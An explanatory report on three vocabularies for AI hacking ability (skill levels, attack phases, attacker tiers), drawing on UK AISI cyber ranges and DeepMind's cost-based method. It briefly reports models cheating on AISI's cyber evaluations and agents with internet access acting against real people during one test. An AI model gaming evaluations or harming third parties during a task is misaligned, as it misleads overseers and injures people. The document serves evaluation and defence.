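# Describing AI hacking ability by attack phase, attacker tier or professional skill level

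## Three ways to say how well an AI can hack

Hacking means getting into other people's computers and networks without permission, usually to steal data, to spy or to stop something from working. AI systems can do a growing part of this work, and governments, AI companies and research institutes test them to find out how large a part. The testers then have to put their results into words, and they have three vocabularies for doing so. Here is one invented AI system in each of them:

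- The system solves practitioner-level security tasks.
- The system can do reconnaissance, exploitation and lateral movement, but it fails at evasion.
- The system is on a par with an organised criminal group.

A skill label, a list of attack phases and an attacker tier can all be true of the same system, and none of them follows from the others. A skill label, such as "practitioner-level", describes a task, or the system that solves it, by the human career stage it is said to match. It indicates how hard a task the system can solve. Attack phases, such as reconnaissance and exploitation, are stages of an intrusion, each with its own aim. A list of them shows which parts of an attack the system can do. An attacker tier, such as "organised criminal group", is a class of attacker with a typical amount of skill, money, staff, time and infrastructure. It indicates whose attacks the system makes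 possible.

Skill labels are the easiest to understand. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a scale from apprentice to expert. The evidence for such a label often comes from capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles set in an isolated environment and solved by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, lists several weaknesses of these puzzles. The tester tells the model exactly what to look for, which real attackers aren't told. The model's training data may include published solutions. Each developer also builds its own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it act over many steps, so scores from different developers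 are hard to compare.

A skill-level label can also mislead. People who solve expert-level puzzles have generally spent years in the trade and have many other skills, such as noticing when a plan has gone wrong, but an AI system that solves the same puzzles may lack those skills. Finding out what else it can do requires looking at a whole attack.

### An intrusion into an office

Suppose someone wants the tender documents of a sixty-person architecture firm because a rival firm will pay for them. The names of the phases that follow, except exploitation and evasion, come from a list maintained by MITRE, an American research organisation.

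The intruder starts with reconnaissance, learning enough about the firm, its staff and its systems to make a plan. She also acquires what she needs for the attack, such as machines to work from, accounts and programs. This is resource development. Initial access is the point at which she gets into the firm's network, say through the receptionist's computer. She gets in by exploitation, which means taking advantage of a flaw in a program, or of somebody's trust, to run her code on a machine that is not hers. MITRE calls the running of that code "execution".

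The intruder can lose access when the receptionist switches off the computer at six, so she wants persistence, which is access that lasts, and command and control, which is a channel for directing the machine from outside.

The tender documents are not on the receptionist's computer. The intruder explores the network (discovery) and finds them on a file server that the receptionist's account cannot open. She therefore needs somebody else's username and password (credential access) or more powerful permissions (privilege escalation). With these she moves through the network from the receptionist's machine to a project manager's, and from there to the server (lateral movement). She has to look around again on each new machine. On the server she gathers the documents (collection), and then she gets them out of the network (exfiltration).

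Throughout the attack, she has been practicing evasion, which means trying to avoid detection by the firm's security software and IT staff. Evasion isn't a separate step in the sequence because an alarm at any point can end the attack.

The sequence of phases from choosing the firm to obtaining the documents is an attack chain, and a tester can measure an AI system against it in two ways. Phase coverage describes which phases the system can perform and how reliably. End-to-end completion means carrying a single attack through every phase it requires. Good coverage does not guarantee completion. If a system succeeds at each of seven phases 90% of the time, and each phase's outcome is independent of the others, it completes the chain in 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%, of its attempts. At 70% per phase, it completes about 8%.

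Real phases are not independent, and intruders can often try again. Two tries at every phase would raise the 48% to about 93%. An intruder who stays unnoticed longer gets more tries, so evasion affects the result more than its single entry in a list of phases would suggest. If the system always fails at one phase, the figure drops to zero unless a person does that phase for it.

Testers can observe a chain of this kind in a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI system can attack safely for a score. A range is much more like a real office network than a puzzle is. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that a range may have no defenders. Without them, the AI system has nobody to hide from, so its success doesn't show whether it can evade detection.

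### Lockheed Martin's seven stages

The best-known attack chain is the intrusion kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the American defence company Lockheed Martin set out in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They took the idea from US military doctrine, which divides the attack on a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The steps form a chain because a failure at any one of them interrupts the whole process. The version for computer intrusions has seven stages. The right-hand column below matches the phases of the office intrusion to these stages. The match is approximate, and evasion has no row because it occurs in every stage.

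| Stage | What the attacker gains | Phases of the office intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | A target, and knowledge about it | Reconnaissance |
| Weaponization | A hostile program in a form fit to send | Resource development |
| Delivery | The program's arrival at the target | Initial access |
| Exploitation | Code of the attacker's own, running on the target's machine | Initial access, execution |
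| Installation | Lasting access | Persistence |
| Command and control | Hands-on control from outside | Command and control |
| Actions on objectives | The original purpose: theft, tampering, disruption, or a way to further machines | Discovery, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement, collection, exfiltration |

The three men wrote for defenders, and their main claim is that attackers have no inherent advantage, because blocking any one stage stops the whole attack. They illustrate this with a campaign of three attempts on the same organisation. In December the defenders block the delivery and in the process discover a previously unknown exploit (a means of taking advantage of a flaw). In March the attackers reuse the exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route, which get past the earlier defences, but a defence at another stage stops them. By June the defenders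 have protection at every stage from weaponization to command and control.

Hutchins and colleagues conclude that a brilliant exploit changes only one step in a longer process, and is wasted if the defender recognises the attacker's other tools and servers. On this account, an AI system that is superb at finding unknown flaws but clumsy at everything else would get nowhere against a well-prepared defender. However, the account assumes that attackers must reuse their tools and infrastructure because intrusions would otherwise cost too much. An AI system that wrote new tools cheaply for each attempt would undermine that assumption and give defenders less reason for confidence.

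As the table shows, six of the seven stages cover the preparations and the first machine, while nearly everything the intruder did after that, including all her lateral movement, falls into the last. This is a more practical drawback for measuring AI, because two systems could both reach "actions on objectives" even if one only opened a few files on the receptionist's computer and the other took over the whole network. *Adversary Models*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, adds that the chain is linear, so it misses attackers who return to earlier stages or work on several at once, and that it leaves out insiders and attacks through a supplier.

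### MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers have been seen to do. MITRE began it in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders already inside a network, and published it in May 2015. The 2015 edition had 96 techniques under 9 tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). The October 2026 edition has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for office and cloud networks alone (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

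A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as credential access. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, such as copying stored passwords out of an operating system, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. Below these are procedures, the specific things that a particular group did in a real attack. All the phases of the office intrusion except exploitation and evasion are ATT&CK tactics.

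Unlike Lockheed Martin's chain, the catalogue has no fixed order. MITRE explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that this is because an attacker's aims change during an operation, and that a single intrusion may not include every tactic. The office intruder went back to discovery on every machine she reached. She never used impact, the tactic of damaging or disrupting systems, because she wanted only a copy of the documents. A technique can also serve more than one aim, so Strom and his colleagues treat tactics as tags and allow a technique to have several. MITRE regards the two models as complementary, and researchers sometimes merge them. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 417 papers that use the catalogue and describes work that uses the tactics as the stages of a chain.

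MITRE changes the tactics from time to time. Collection used to be part of exfiltration. MITRE added impact in 2019 because the older tactics suited spies and thieves better than people who wipe disks or hold data to ransom. In April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), it split "Defense Evasion" into Stealth (hiding one's actions) and Defense Impairment (breaking defenders' tools so that they cannot see or trust what is happening). "Evasion" in the chapters that follow covers both. Older material, such as *Credential Access (TA0006)* from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, still has the undivided tactic. Readers therefore need to know the edition to interpret a claim that an AI system "covers twelve tactics".

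Strom and colleagues warn defenders against using the catalogue as a checklist, and their reasons also apply to assessing an AI system by ticking off which of the 227 techniques it can perform. Some techniques are ordinary. Looking up a computer's own network settings is in the catalogue because intruders do it, but so does anyone repairing a connection, and an AI system is no more dangerous for being able to do it. Each technique also has many procedures, which nobody can list in advance, so a system may manage an easy version of a technique and fail at the one a given target requires.

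The catalogue also draws mainly on public reports of past incidents, and Strom and his colleagues say that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. MITRE keeps the catalogue current, and the October 2026 edition includes new techniques that involve AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. But if an AI system attacked in a wholly new way, the catalogue would have no matching entry until someone detected the attack and documented it.

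### Where attacker tiers come from

A list of phases does not show who the attacker is. A teenager and an intelligence service both do reconnaissance, and Strom and colleagues advise against identifying a group by its techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones. Threat intelligence, the study of who attacks whom, how and why, therefore also describes the attackers. *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain*, Lockheed Martin's page about its model, defines a threat as a person or persons with intent, opportunity and capability. The kill chain was a response to one class of attacker, the "advanced persistent threat". Hutchins and colleagues define this class only partly by technical skill. Its members are trained, but they are also well resourced and run campaigns that last years, targeting sensitive economic, proprietary or national security information.

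Some classifications rate skill and resources separately. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.0. Part 1* describes STIX, a standard language for exchanging information about threats. Its section *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication* lists seven levels of skill: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. The lowest level is a complete novice, and the highest is an attacker who can influence supply chains to introduce weaknesses into other people's products. Section *6.2 Attack Resource Level* has a separate scale for resources, which runs from an individual acting alone to a national government and is based on a scheme that Intel published in 2007. Two scales are useful because, as the standard points out, a highly skilled innovator may have almost no resources, while someone with minimal skill may have the backing of an organised crime ring.

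An attacker tier combines these scales of skill and resources into one. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, has six tiers, with mere nuisances at the bottom, and the research institute RAND has five levels. Seven levels of skill and six of resources would allow 42 combinations, but a scale with five or six tiers keeps only those in which skill and resources rise together. It leaves out skilled attackers with few resources and well-funded attackers with little skill. That is a reasonable simplification for human attackers, since money and talent tend to go together, but an AI system is much more likely to have one without the other.

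A high tier includes more than skill. It includes money for tools and people, enough staff to work on several targets or several phases of an attack at once, and the patience to carry on after months of failure. It also includes infrastructure, meaning the servers and accounts from which the group operates, and access to secret flaws, which are software weaknesses that the maker doesn't yet know about and so can't have fixed. An earlier STIX scale, the STIX Project's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, describes its "innovators" as finding most of these flaws and as having operational security, the habit of hiding one's own activities. The last ingredient is tolerance of exposure. An intelligence service may abandon a promising operation for fear of discovery, while a criminal beyond the reach of the police may not mind being discovered.

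An AI model has only some of these advantages. Its operator has to supply the money and servers. The model may well make up for a lack of staff or patience, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that fully autonomous systems could run continuously and against many targets at once. If it can find unknown flaws by itself, having a private stock of them is less of an advantage. The operator still bears the risk of exposure. So calling an AI system "state-level" leaves unclear which of a state's advantages it is supposed to have.

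### Equalling an attacker and helping one

The term "state-level" is ambiguous in a second way, which causes more trouble. It can mean that the AI system equals a state's hackers and, given a target, will do by itself what they would do. Or it can mean that the system helps those hackers do more than they could without it. This help is called uplift, the improvement in what a person or group can do when they add AI to the tools they already have.

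Neither claim implies the other. A criminal gang might be able to manage every phase of the office intrusion except getting in. Initial access is then the gang's bottleneck, a phase that takes so much effort, skill or money that it limits how many attacks are tried or succeed. An AI system that can do only this phase does not match any attacker, since it cannot complete an attack by itself, but it would let the gang carry out the whole intrusion. A different system might carry out the office intrusion from start to finish without help. That system would match the gang at its best, but it may add nothing to the abilities of an intelligence service that has been doing such intrusions for twenty years.

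AI may still help an intelligence service attack more targets. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, distinguish capability uplift, which makes sophisticated attacks possible for more people, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and scale of attacks. The intelligence service gets throughput uplift, so it can break into a hundred offices in the time it used to spend on one.

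The two claims also need different details to be precise. A claim that an AI system equals an attacker must include the target, because a gang that can break into a neglected network may fail completely against one with prompt patching, strong login checks and active monitoring. A claim that an AI system helps an attacker must include how capable the attacker is without it and with it. "Uplift for novices" could mean that novices improve slightly or that they can do the work of professionals, and only the second would be alarming.

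Claims that an AI system matches an attacker and claims that it helps one also need different evidence. To test the first, a tester can run the system alone in a cyber range and see how far it gets. Testing the second requires human participants, whom researchers split into two groups in an uplift trial, usually at random. They give one group the AI system and the other only existing alternatives, such as a search engine, then compare how well both groups do on the same security tasks. The result describes only the people who took part, so a trial with students doesn't show how much the same system would help a gang with years of practice and its own tools.

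## The UK AI Security Institute's skill labels and its 32-step simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models for hacking ability since 2023. It gives the models separate puzzles, each with a skill label, and also has them attack cyber ranges, where it counts the steps they complete. Because the same models take both tests, AISI's results show how well skill labels predict a model's success in a whole attack.

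### From apprentice to expert

AISI calls the puzzles "narrow cyber tasks" because each one tests a specific skill in a self-contained setting. The skills include finding and exploiting flaws in software, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without seeing its source code). The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI's July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 of them, at four levels.

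| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 defines a task's level by the skill and experience a person would need to complete it. In that report, "apprentice" means less than one year of experience, but in the institute's comparison of July 2026 it means roughly one to three years. Someone in the first months of a security job can do much less than someone in the third year, so the label is hard to interpret without the document's date.

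AISI reports a model's success rate at each skill level instead of giving the model a single label. People who repeat the result often leave out these rates, so a headline about an "expert-level" AI could refer to a model that solved one expert task once or one that solves nearly all of them.

In late 2023, the best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice tasks. By the time of the Trends Report, the best models averaged about 50%. During 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert tasks for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The trade publication UC Today reports a success rate above 85% for the same model on apprentice tasks.

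AISI measured these last two percentages with different limits on how many tokens the model could use in one attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for an apprentice task and 50 million for an expert one. With 50 million tokens, Mythos Preview would probably have done even better on the apprentice tasks, so the gap between 85% and 73% understates how much harder the expert tasks are.

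AISI also uses the narrow tasks to measure the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, explains the method. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the time for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then rose well above that trend.

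This measure is more exact than a career stage, but it has the same weakness. AISI points out that AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard. If the order of difficulty is different for models, a model that passes an expert task may still fail tasks rated below it.

### Thirty-two steps through a company network

A real intruder has to use each success to reach the next machine, which narrow tasks don't test because they end when the model finds the flag. To test this ability, AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The designers planted flaws in a sequence that leads through the network.

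The attack starts with the intruder already having access to the network. In the office intrusion, this would mean starting on the receptionist's computer and having to take control of the whole firm. The range therefore does not test whether a model can gain initial access.

According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), each attempt is scored by the share of the 32 steps that the model completes within 100 million tokens. AISI tells the model when it has finished, but not about partial progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the steps fall into nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI usually runs ten attempts per model, so it can report both the average number of steps completed, which indicates how far into the attack the model gets, and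 the number of attempts that complete the attack end to end.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released two months earlier, averaged 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

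Two more results come from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British institute wrote with its American counterpart, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the range once. By then, four closed models had completed it.

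| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

About four fifths of Mythos Preview's average lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts that completed all 32 steps. Those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in its ten attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

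Ten attempts is also a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval), and six in ten with a rate of about 26% to 88%. Some of the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be luck, although the newer version also completed a second range that the older one had failed to complete.

The range shows where a model stops, but often not why. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says such a stall could mean the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could no longer keep a long plan going. Because the steps have a fixed order, a model that never gets past step 11 can't attempt step 12, so a low score doesn't rule out great ability in the later phases. A human attacker who could do the missing step might find that the model does most of the rest.

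An older AISI range avoided this problem. It had nine flags, each reached through a sequence of actions, and the Trends Report shows how models did on the first three in isolation. Models were getting better at the easiest one but rarely captured the other two. This tests phase coverage but doesn't show whether a model could have linked the phases. AISI also gave each flag a difficulty level, so the test combined skill labels with attack steps.

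### Cooling Tower and Zero Energy

AISI's second range in the spring of 2026 was Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

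By then AISI needed harder ranges, so it built a series of them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported on the hardest, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a route through it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

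The models started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

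Zero Energy is better evidence than The Last Ones about how models perform against a hardened target, meaning a system that follows current good practice, but it falls short of being one itself. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Zero Energy also has no planned attack route, so there is no list of steps for scoring partial success. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore weaker evidence of its phase coverage than Opus 4.6's 16 steps out of 32 are of its own.

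### Comparing the two descriptions of one model

The first version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time. On The Last Ones, it completed 22 of 32 steps on average and finished the attack in three of ten attempts. A model that did so well on the hardest tasks was likely to be among the strongest in the range, and this one was the strongest AISI had tested.

The expert score was a poor predictor of how often the model would finish the attack. A 73% score on separate puzzles can't be converted into the 30% on a long attack, because small chances of failure add up over 32 steps and a puzzle doesn't test whether the model remembers what it found on an earlier machine. GPT-5.5 is an even clearer example. Even with the small token budget, it succeeded every time on five of AISI's six longest narrow tasks, which would each take an expert more than eight hours, but it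 finished The Last Ones only 3 times in 10.

Skill scores also failed to show how far ahead Mythos Preview was. UC Today notes that its scores on isolated tasks were similar to those of GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but it was the only one of the four to finish the 32-step simulated attack. Nor did an expert-level score predict that the model would get stuck in the office IT part of Cooling Tower.

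Two open-weight models did worse in the long attack, The Last Ones, than expected from their scores on the narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four levels, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is about three months older than Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. This difference affects policy because AISI uses the gap between open and closed models to estimate how long defenders have before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. For GLM-5.2, the gap is four months when measured on the narrow tasks and almost seven months when measured on The Last Ones.

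AISI treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact number of months, but a less convincing one for preferring the skill scores as a guide to complete attacks. The ranges test whether a model can carry out a complete attack, while the narrow tasks test only some of the skills it would need.

### Nobody is watching

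The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A model can keep trying an action that a real security team would have noticed the first time, so its score provides almost no information about how well it can avoid detection.

The absence of defenders limits what AISI can conclude. From its evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI concludes that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access, but is not sure whether it could attack well-defended systems. This wording is much more useful than "expert-level" because it specifies the target and where the attack begins.

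Zero Energy filled only part of the gap, because its machines ran automatic protection software but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, who warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, so a team on duty would have had that long to notice it.

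However, many real organisations have no such team. Haigh also observed that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A range without defenders may be fairly realistic for a sixty-person architecture firm with nobody on duty at night. It is much too easy a target to represent a bank or a defence ministry, so a result that is alarming for the firm can be inconclusive for them.

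### Budgets, safeguards and tasks that are too easy

A model can score low because it reached the token limit, even if it could have done better with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on the narrow tasks were still improving as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving near 100 million. Sonnet 4.5 was not, and seems to have been too weak to benefit from more tokens. The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score that was still below the maximum, so more tokens alone would probably not have turned its six successes into ten.

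Results also depend on the scaffold. In one AISI experiment, two weeks of work on the scaffold raised a model's success rate on cyber tasks by almost ten percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. A determined attacker could do the same work, so AISI's results are often closer to the minimum a model can do than the maximum.

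AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and AISI and CAISI did the same with the American models in the Kimi K3 comparison. Disabling safeguards is the right way to find out what a model can do, but an ordinary customer who asks the public version to attack a network would face refusals and monitoring that the test left out. The Zero Energy test also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

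The narrow tasks are also limited in difficulty. The longest would take a human expert 12 hours, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The trend therefore describes models held to a low token limit that no serious attacker would accept. The expert tasks leave little room to distinguish the best models, and the 70-task subset has only eight expert tasks, so a single task can change the expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

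Ranges also become too easy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

A successful attempt can also be misleading. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats on a puzzle or a range can get credit for a skill it has not used, so testers have to check how it reached the answer as well as whether the answer is right.

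### Why AISI still needs the labels

AISI has reason to keep the skill labels despite their many weaknesses, because the narrow tasks have advantages that no range has so far matched. The first is that they are cheaper to build. A tester can write a self-contained puzzle without building a network around it, and can replace one puzzle without changing the others. The narrow tasks are not obviously cheaper to run, though. Opus 4.6 used about $15 of tokens on each of the tasks it reliably solved and about $85 on a full attempt at a range. At those prices, one pass through 70 tasks would cost about $1,060 and ten attempts at the range about $850.

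Realistic tests also carry risks. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened its controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Narrow tasks also let AISI compare models over several years. It can run the same 70 tasks with the same token limit on old and new models, and dozens of tasks give a steadier estimate than ten attempts at one attack. The doubling times of eight and 4.7 months come entirely from these tasks. AISI did not use its ranges for that calculation because it had only two. Zero Energy also differs from The Last Ones in its defences and goal, and it has no planted route, so a model's results on the two cannot form a single trend.

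The labels are also easy to understand, which serves one aim of the Trends Report, a shared understanding of AI among governments, industry and the public. A minister who has never heard of lateral movement can see what it means that models went from failing almost all apprentice tasks to solving most expert ones in about two and a half years. "Step 22 of 32" means little to anyone who doesn't know the steps. The direction and speed of change may matter more than the exact phase at which a model gets stuck when governments decide how urgently to fund better defences.

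Skill scores can also give early warning. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and the first complete attack on The Last Ones came in April 2026. A government that took the first expert-level success seriously would have had about a year to prepare before a model could take over a simulated company network by itself. One case doesn't show that the gap will usually be a year. The narrow tasks can give such a warning again only if AISI keeps adding tasks that the best models fail.

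## Google DeepMind's evaluation by attack phase

AISI's scores on The Last Ones give all 32 steps the same weight, so a step that would take a human attacker five minutes counts as much as one that would take five hours. Two models with the same score may therefore differ greatly in how much work they would save a criminal. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a method that accounts for the attacker's costs. They divide an attack into the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain, estimate what each stage costs a human attacker, and test how much AI could reduce that cost.

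### Costs instead of scores

Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a new model's very high score on reverse-engineering puzzles wouldn't help a company's head of security decide whether to buy protection against reverse engineering, change the company's emergency plans or do nothing. The score shows how good the model is but not which attacks will become easier.

They argue that the main danger is AI reducing the money, time or skill needed for stages that have so far been expensive, slow or impossible for less skilled attackers. One of their examples is the search for secret flaws, known as zero-day vulnerabilities. The search can take specialists months, so few attackers attempt it, but many more could if an AI system did most of the work. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that reducing these requirements makes attacks on a larger scale more likely.

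A high score on a cheap phase of an attack can matter less than a mediocre score on an expensive one. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to prepare the exploit and $3,000 to install lasting access. A model that does the installation flawlessly saves the attacker 3%, while one that only halves the cost of the exploit saves 30%, enough for about 43% more attacks on the same budget.

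Cost here includes money, time, labour, specialist knowledge and the difficulty of repeating an attack against many targets. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises AI companies to look for the bottlenecks where AI could give attackers meaningful uplift.

### From 12,000 attempts to a heat map

The method has four stages. It starts with a "basket" of typical attacks, an idea that the researchers took from the measurement of inflation. Statisticians follow the price of a basket of ordinary purchases, and DeepMind wants to follow the price of a basket of attacks. To fill it, the researchers used a catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, and other incident records from Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They chose seven types of attack:

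- Phishing tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a hostile file.
- Malware attacks use hostile programs, such as the WannaCry ransomware of 2017.
- Denial of service floods a website or network so that nobody can use it.
- Man-in-the-middle attacks secretly read or change the traffic between two parties.
- SQL injection makes a website's database obey the attacker.
- Zero-day attacks exploit a flaw that the maker doesn't know about.
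- Cross-site scripting plants code on a website that then runs in visitors' browsers.

The researchers then looked for the bottlenecks in each type of attack. For phishing, these included gathering information about the victim and preparing the hostile file or link. For denial of service, they included generating enough traffic and getting it past the target's filters. The researchers drew their initial list from the records of Mandiant, a Google-owned company that helps organisations recover from breaches, and checked it by surveying specialists.

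Next, they chose tests of the skills needed at the bottlenecks. Finally, they used the results to judge how far AI could lower the cost of each stage. They present these judgements as a heat map, a coloured grid with a row for each type of attack and a column for each stage. Defenders can use it to decide which stage to protect first.

The seven attack types overlap. A ransomware attack may begin with phishing and spread through a zero-day flaw, so it can belong to three of the types, and adding up costs across them would count some costs more than once. The 12,000 attempts, like Anthropic's later map of 832 banned accounts, show only where attackers have tried to use AI, and not whether it made any part of an attack cheaper.

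### The price of thirteen famous attacks

For the survey, Rodriguez and colleagues recruited ten Google specialists in offensive security, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The specialists estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen attacks from 2010 or later that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. The attacks include the Stuxnet sabotage program, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the theft of data from Equifax.

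The specialists had to imagine an attacker with the median skill of a Google security expert and no AI tools. Each took two attacks, read a detailed description of every stage, and estimated ranges for the days of work and for direct expenses such as hardware. They rated their confidence in each estimate and gave the minimum that a sophisticated attacker might need.

For each of seven attacks, two specialists made estimates, read each other's reasoning and could then revise their estimates. For each of the other six, one specialist made the estimates and a colleague commented on them anonymously.

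The researchers converted days of work into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and calculated each stage's share of the total. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if its share was at least 10%. The last column below shows the dollars converted back into days, assuming 250 working days a year.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost | Working days |
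|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 of 13 | 35.94% | $206,700 | 103 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 of 13 | 19.20% | $44,800 | 22 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 of 13 | 17.60% | $525,000 | 263 |
| Exploitation | 4 of 13 | 9.82% | $19,300 | 10 |
| Delivery | 4 of 13 | 8.30% | $15,800 | 8 |
| Command and control | 3 of 13 | 6.40% | $17,300 | 9 |
| Installation | 2 of 13 | 3.20% | $8,300 | 4 |

Reconnaissance and weaponization together make up 55% of the average attack's cost. Most of this work happens before the attacker touches the target's network, where the defender can't see it. The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside the network, so it leaves out much of the work that the specialists considered most expensive.

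The seven shares are probably averages over all thirteen attacks, including those in which the stage cost very little. Rodriguez and colleagues instead describe the figures for weaponization and reconnaissance as averages over the attacks in which those stages were bottlenecks. A stage counts as a bottleneck only if its share is at least 10%, so if the whole column had been calculated that way, no figure would be below 10%, but four of the seven are. The seven shares also add up to 100.46%, which is roughly what averages over all thirteen attacks would add up to.

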